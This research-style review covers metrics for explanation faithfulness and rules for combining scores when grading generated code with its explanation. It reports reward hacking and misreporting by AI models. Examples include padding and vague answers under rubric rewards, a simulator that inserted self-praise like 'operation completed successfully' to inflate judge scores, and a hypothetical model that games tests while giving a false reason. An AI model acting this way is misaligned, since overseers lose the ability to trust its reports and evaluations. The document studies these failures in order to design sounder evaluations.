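*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) introduces a more systematic test called *Causal Diagnosticity*. It uses two edited copies of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. Both copies answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, the first because it was edited to treat Berlin as the capital and the second because it was edited to treat London as the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to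 the second.

A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Its *diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does so, with ties counting as half:

*D* = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A metric that scored explanations at random would get 0.5. The table shows results for five metrics, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Several-step questions |
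|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens: replace the reasoning with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering: cut the reasoning short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

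Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. It worked because Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the model's confidence in its answer fell. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, the fact-checking score for Qwen dropped from 0.83 to 0.50. Several of the other metrics scored close to chance, so it is less reassuring that many of the explanations that failed the hint test passed "other metrics".

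The poor result in the Simulatability row may not apply to NSG, because the two measures use different questions. Simulatability here measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer to the same question. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they will usually tie, and ties push the score to 0.5. NSG uses new questions, on which the Berlin and London explanations could lead to different predictions. Zaman and Srivastava did not test NSG.

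The known reasons are also only as reliable as the edits. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the model's instructions instead of changing its parameters. To test whether an edit had worked, they checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the new facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. The analogy scores are therefore weak evidence about the metrics.

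None of the four tasks involved code. A coding version could give one copy of a model a house rule that lists must have at most ten items, and give another copy an example that happens to show ten items. Both might write `valid[:10]` and cite the house rule as the reason, though only the first copy was given it. A useful metric would distinguish the first copy's true explanation from the second's false one.

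### Whether prediction is enough

Much of the disagreement about these results comes from two meanings of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues distinguish *causal* faithfulness, which requires the written explanation to have helped produce the answer, from *explanatory* faithfulness, the kind they study, which requires it to describe how the answer was actually produced. If a model writes a comment after its code, the comment didn't help produce the code, but it can still give the right reason for it. Mayne and colleagues also expect models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the causal standard would apply to fewer and fewer explanations.

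There is still a good argument for asking why the model wrote the code that way. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge evidence that explanations are more faithful when the answer depends on them. In 21,272 runs where models received clues too complex to use without a chain of thought, researchers found only three cases in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and its reasoning steps. A chain of thought that the model needs for a hard programming task may therefore deserve more trust than a summary it adds afterwards.

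The deeper objection is that an explanation can predict behaviour and still give a false reason for it. Suppose a model writes a lookup table to pass the tests but says it did so for speed. Someone who believes this will correctly predict another table the next time the request includes tests. Their prediction will fail only when the tests are removed and the model writes an ordinary function. Checking predictions can therefore expose a false reason, but only on inputs where the true and false reasons lead to different results. Mayne and colleagues draw their inputs from existing data to keep them realistic, and that data may contain few such inputs.

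Critics of explanations set a higher standard. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that chains of thought often diverge from the computation behind an answer and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) found that explanations generally don't contain enough information to account for a model's output. They tested this with alternative inputs that the model itself generated from each explanation. Their finding is compatible with the positive NSG results, since an explanation can improve predictions of a model's output and still fall far short of accounting for it.

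Prose may be unable to give a full causal account of why a model wrote its code. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that a model's computation runs in parallel across many parts, so a readable narrative has to compress it and leave things out. This justifies omitting minor influences, but not replacing the true cause with a false one, such as "for speed".

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on the decision it informs. A developer who wants to know how a model will handle similar requests can use an explanation that predicts this well, even if its account of the cause is rough. Someone checking whether a model games its tests needs a more faithful explanation, because a model that does so may behave as its explanation implies until the tests are gone. Mayne and colleagues say that NSG measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety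 is critical. They also leave open whether their results would hold for a model with a reason to mislead.

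## How should the separate scores be combined?

The right way to combine the scores depends on the decision they inform, because any single total lets a strength in one quality hide a weakness in another. Suppose models P and Q each write a function and an explanation of it. Evaluators measure the share of tests the code passes, the share of the explanation's claims that are true, the share of ten important behaviours the explanation covers, and the share of readers who can correctly say what the explanation claims.

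| Output | Code tests | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Q | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

P has the better code, but its explanation might contain 18 claims, nine of them false, while Q's contains eight, all true.

### Four rules and the decisions they suit

| Rule | P | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average of all four scores | 0.85 | 0.825 | P wins |
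| Minimum accuracy of 0.9 | Fails | Passes | Only Q is acceptable |
| Harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage | 0.64 | 0.89 | Q wins |
| Profile with no total | Better on three scores | Better on one | No ranking |

A *weighted average* multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. With equal weights, P ranks above Q because its leads of 0.2 on tests, 0.1 on coverage and 0.3 on clarity outweigh its deficit of 0.5 on accuracy. The order reverses if accuracy's share of the total weight rises from 25 per cent to more than about 29 per cent and the other three scores split the rest equally. The average also credits P for clarity, although a false claim does more harm when readers understand it.

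Averaging the scores works when a gain in one quality can make up for a loss in another. A team might use an average to choose among outputs that already meet its basic standards, or to track one system across versions.

A *minimum requirement* suits a decision to accept or reject. *Agents' Last Exam* (*Agents' Last Exam*, 2026) has a manufacturing task that earns no credit for the shape of a part unless the cutting tool avoids collisions. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, combines minimum requirements with an average:

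score = *G* × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Here *v*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if criterion *i* is met and 0 if it isn't, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the criterion's weight. *G* is 1 if every mandatory requirement is met and 0 otherwise.

A minimum on accuracy alone would accept Q, whose code fails a fifth of its tests. A developer deciding whether to merge the code would also require every test to pass, and so would reject both outputs. The cut-off also allows more false claims in longer explanations. A minimum of 0.9 rejects an explanation with one false claim out of eight, but accepts one with two false claims out of twenty.

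The *harmonic mean* of accuracy and coverage, the formula behind F1, suits comparisons between explanations of the same code, because a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on the other. It doesn't measure the code or the clarity of the prose. Q still scores higher on a harmonic mean of all four scores, but only by 0.81 to 0.78.

A *profile* lists the scores without a total. It suits a developer deciding what to fix, since it shows that P needs a new explanation and Q needs better code. It also suits published benchmarks, whose readers may care about different scores. But it ranks two outputs only when one is at least as good as the other on every score.

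### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

Suppose a judge gives clear explanations 0.9 for clarity and unclear ones 0.3, but gives accurate explanations 0.7 for accuracy and inaccurate ones 0.5. With equal weights, making an unclear explanation clear raises the total score three times as much as making an inaccurate one accurate. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "reward gain" for the difference between the average score of responses that meet a criterion and that of responses that don't. A criterion's influence on the total is its weight multiplied by its reward gain.

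Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap is not a dependable remedy. Fan and colleagues rescaled them using the correct verdict for each criterion, which an evaluator would not normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses that it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 per cent on another. Part of the reason is that stretching a small gap also magnifies the random error in the scores. Evaluators should still check how far each score moves the total.

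### Weighting errors by severity

If an explanation makes ten claims and one is false, its plain accuracy is 0.9, however serious the error is. If an explanation of a clean-up script falsely claims that the script backs up each file before deleting it, someone could lose data. If the false claim is that the script stores a count in `n`, when the variable is called `total`, probably nothing happens.

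A severity weight *s*<sub>i</sub> for each claim separates them:

weighted accuracy = Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *s*<sub>i</sub>

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. With a weight of 10 for the backup claim and 1 for each of the others, the false backup claim lowers accuracy to 0.47, while the wrong variable name leaves it at 0.95. The weights should reflect what the reader will do with the explanation. A wrong variable name is harmless in a summary but could stop a program if a developer copies it into other code.

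Weights alone do not protect against padding, which also dilutes ReFEree's average. Adding 81 trivial true claims would raise the explanation with the false backup claim back to 0.9. A more robust rule lets one severe error override the total. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), a single critical flag, such as one for invented evidence, sets the score to zero.

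*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones. A response gets zero if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *DoGBench* caps the score instead of setting it to zero.

With an override, a single false alarm can also reject an accurate explanation. If every claim had to pass, a checker that wrongly fails 5 per cent of true claims, with independent errors, would reject 40 per cent of explanations that make ten claims, all of them true. It therefore makes sense to reserve the override for a few severe claims and to confirm each failure by running the code or asking a person.

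Omissions can be just as severe, and no weighting of the claims can detect them. If the code deletes data, the explanation should therefore fail unless it mentions the deletion.

### How short, vague and long explanations exploit a score

The nearly empty explanation "Returns a list of prices" has perfect accuracy but covers nothing, so the harmonic mean of its accuracy and coverage is zero. A score based only on coverage would not penalise false claims. A model could score well by listing every behaviour that a price-cleaning function might plausibly have, because the list would probably include the three real ones.

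Models learn both tricks when trained on general factual questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of true claims produced shorter, less detailed answers. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two human raters found that biographies from a model trained for factuality were vaguer than the original model's.

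Rewarding detail as well created another loophole. When Chen and colleagues asked one early model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They responded with a reward that has three parts:

reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* *B*

*F* is the number of true claims and *T* is the total number of claims. *B* is 1 if a model judge rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weight *λ* sets the importance of detail, and *μ* sets the importance of overall quality, including relevance. The trained model's rate of false claims was 23.1 percentage points lower, and it made 23 per cent more true claims.

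Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, could not reproduce the increase in detail, but they used only a tenth of the original training. In their version, the share of claims that were true rose slightly, but the number of true claims fell. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of its biographies. Another method they tested, designed for short questions, gave one-word answers to questions that needed long answers.

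The weight on each score can determine which trick a model learns. *A²Search* (2025) trained a model to answer questions with several valid answers, using a reward based partly on F1. The model gave about one answer per question when the weight on F1 was large, but when the weight was small it listed many, so that at least one was likely to be right.

Padding can inflate even the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage. If P added 18 trivial true claims to its explanation, its accuracy would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 and its harmonic mean from 0.64 to 0.82, even though all nine false claims would remain. Reporting the number of false claims alongside accuracy reveals the padding, because adding true claims can't reduce that number.

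Some scores replace coverage with a target number of true claims. Amatya and colleagues use F1@*K*, which treats any *K* true claims as full recall. An explanation of `clean_prices` could reach the target with trivial claims and never mention the limit of ten. A list of required behaviours avoids this problem.

### Explanation as one of five coding preferences

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *CodeUltraFeedback* to grade explanations alongside other qualities of generated code. For each of 10,000 programming instructions, they collected answers from four models chosen at random from a pool of 14. GPT-3.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. The five qualities, which they call coding preferences, were instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability and style.

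GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged 4.04 for explanation and 3.98 over all five preferences. GPT-3.5's own answers came second, at 3.76 and 3.69. But each instruction was assigned only one preference, so no answer received all five scores. The overall average therefore summarizes a model's performance across different tasks, and can't be used to identify an output like P, which has good code and a false explanation.

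The ratings also do not measure descriptive accuracy. Weyssow and colleagues define the explanation preference as providing detailed explanations that help users understand the code. Their readability form covers whether comments are clear, concise, relevant and comprehensible, but not whether they are true.

CodeLlama-7B, a small open-weight model, was then trained on the ratings. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, it beat every larger open-weight model in the comparison. The gains were less clear with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, although the model still beat two larger CodeLlama models. Part of the improvement may therefore be specific to GPT-3.5's scoring. The trained model also passed more code tests, so training for better ratings did not make its code less correct.

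### The risk of training on the combined score

The choice of weights may matter little on average when the outputs already exist. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting and grouping them. With both judges, accuracy at picking the better of two responses stayed between 71 and 73 per cent.

Training is different because the model can change its outputs to suit the rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions and varied how the reward combined the same criteria. A model judge then scored how fully the answers covered a checklist like the one used in training. It also scored how appropriate they were, using criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training.

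| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One judgement of the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With a weighted sum, the model could miss the main decision, such as whether to call an ambulance, and make up the lost points with easy advice. Changing the weights did not help. Requiring all the criteria in a group to be met together recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but so did a single judgement of the whole list, so the result does not show that strict minimums are the best rule. The effect of the weighted sum also varied by subject, and appropriateness rose in creative and other writing tasks.

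The content of the criteria matters too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 per cent concerned errors or unwanted content. After a model was trained on medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct and less concise.

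Xu, Feng and colleagues propose training coding models on a reward for both correct code and good explanations. In one of their examples, a server should accept only `.png` images, and the explanation earns a reward only if it discusses this restriction. A model could learn to mention the restriction without enforcing it, unless the reward also required the code to reject other files.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) documents a model that learned to praise its own output. The model simulates an agent's environment, for instance by predicting what the terminal would display after a command. A model judge compared each prediction with the real output and rated the prediction's format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality from 1 to 5. The reward was five times the average rating, up to 25 points. Some tasks also had an automatic check worth 0 or 25 points, and the two rewards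 were combined in a ratio of nine to one.

The model began inserting assurances into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both changes raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The model was a simulator, but a coding agent that learned the same habit might add "all tests pass" to its work reports. Yang and colleagues warn that if an evaluator credits such statements without checking the records, it rewards agents for what they report instead of what they did.

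The Qwen Team used three defences. Automatic checks tied part of the reward to correctness, and the judge required an exact match wherever there was only one right output. The team also gave the judge only the prediction, so that praise in the model's reasoning could not affect the score. The automatic checks alone would probably not have been enough. If the nine-to-one ratio applies within each reward, raising the judge's average rating by one point adds 4.5 points, while passing the check adds only 2.5.

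Self-praise does not fool every judge. Yang and colleagues cite a test in which fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Before training on a score, evaluators can test it by editing some outputs and seeing how the total changes. In such a test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. For `clean_prices`, the edits could include adding trivia, deleting the limit of ten and inserting "fully tested". A sound score should fall sharply after the deletion and not rise after either addition.

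### A procedure for scoring code with its explanation

Before looking at any outputs, evaluators should list the important behaviours, mark the severe ones and set the minimum requirements. Otherwise they may adjust the rules to favour a particular output. They can then work through six steps:

1. **Test the code.** Run the tests without showing anyone the explanation. If a model judge also grades the code, remove the comments and record its verdict before it sees any prose.
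2. **Check the claims.** Split the explanation into claims and run the code wherever a run can settle one. Compare claims about the work with the logs. For the rest, use a separate judge call for each claim and keep its reasons, as *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading by criteria, does. Mark a claim as unresolved if the evidence can't settle it.
3. **Check coverage.** Compare the true claims with the list of behaviours, and report any severe omission separately.
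4. **Test readers.** Ask intended readers what the explanation says and what the code will do on new inputs. Give a similar group the code without the explanation, to show whether the explanation helps.
5. **Report each score with its uncertainty.** Apply the minimum requirements first. If a decision needs a total, publish its formula beside the separate scores.
6. **Have people audit a sample.** Draw it at random from new outputs, and include explanations that passed as well as those that failed.

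The uncertainty can be large enough to change the ranking. If Q's clarity score of 0.7 means that seven of ten readers understood the explanation, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. Q's average could then be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.87, so Q may not be worse than P, which averages 0.85.

Model judges add their own uncertainty. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), repeating identical requests changed between 7.4 and 13.8 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the model. Evaluators should repeat some judgements to measure this variation. When calculating intervals across many outputs, they should also treat each explanation as one unit, because false claims tend to cluster within explanations.

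An audit needs examples that were not used to tune the judge, because a judge can overfit to its tuning examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 code repositories.

The rarer severe errors need to be, the more explanations evaluators have to check. If they check 60 randomly chosen explanations and find no severe false claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 explanations without a severe error. For code that can delete data, having a person check every claim about deletion may be more practical.
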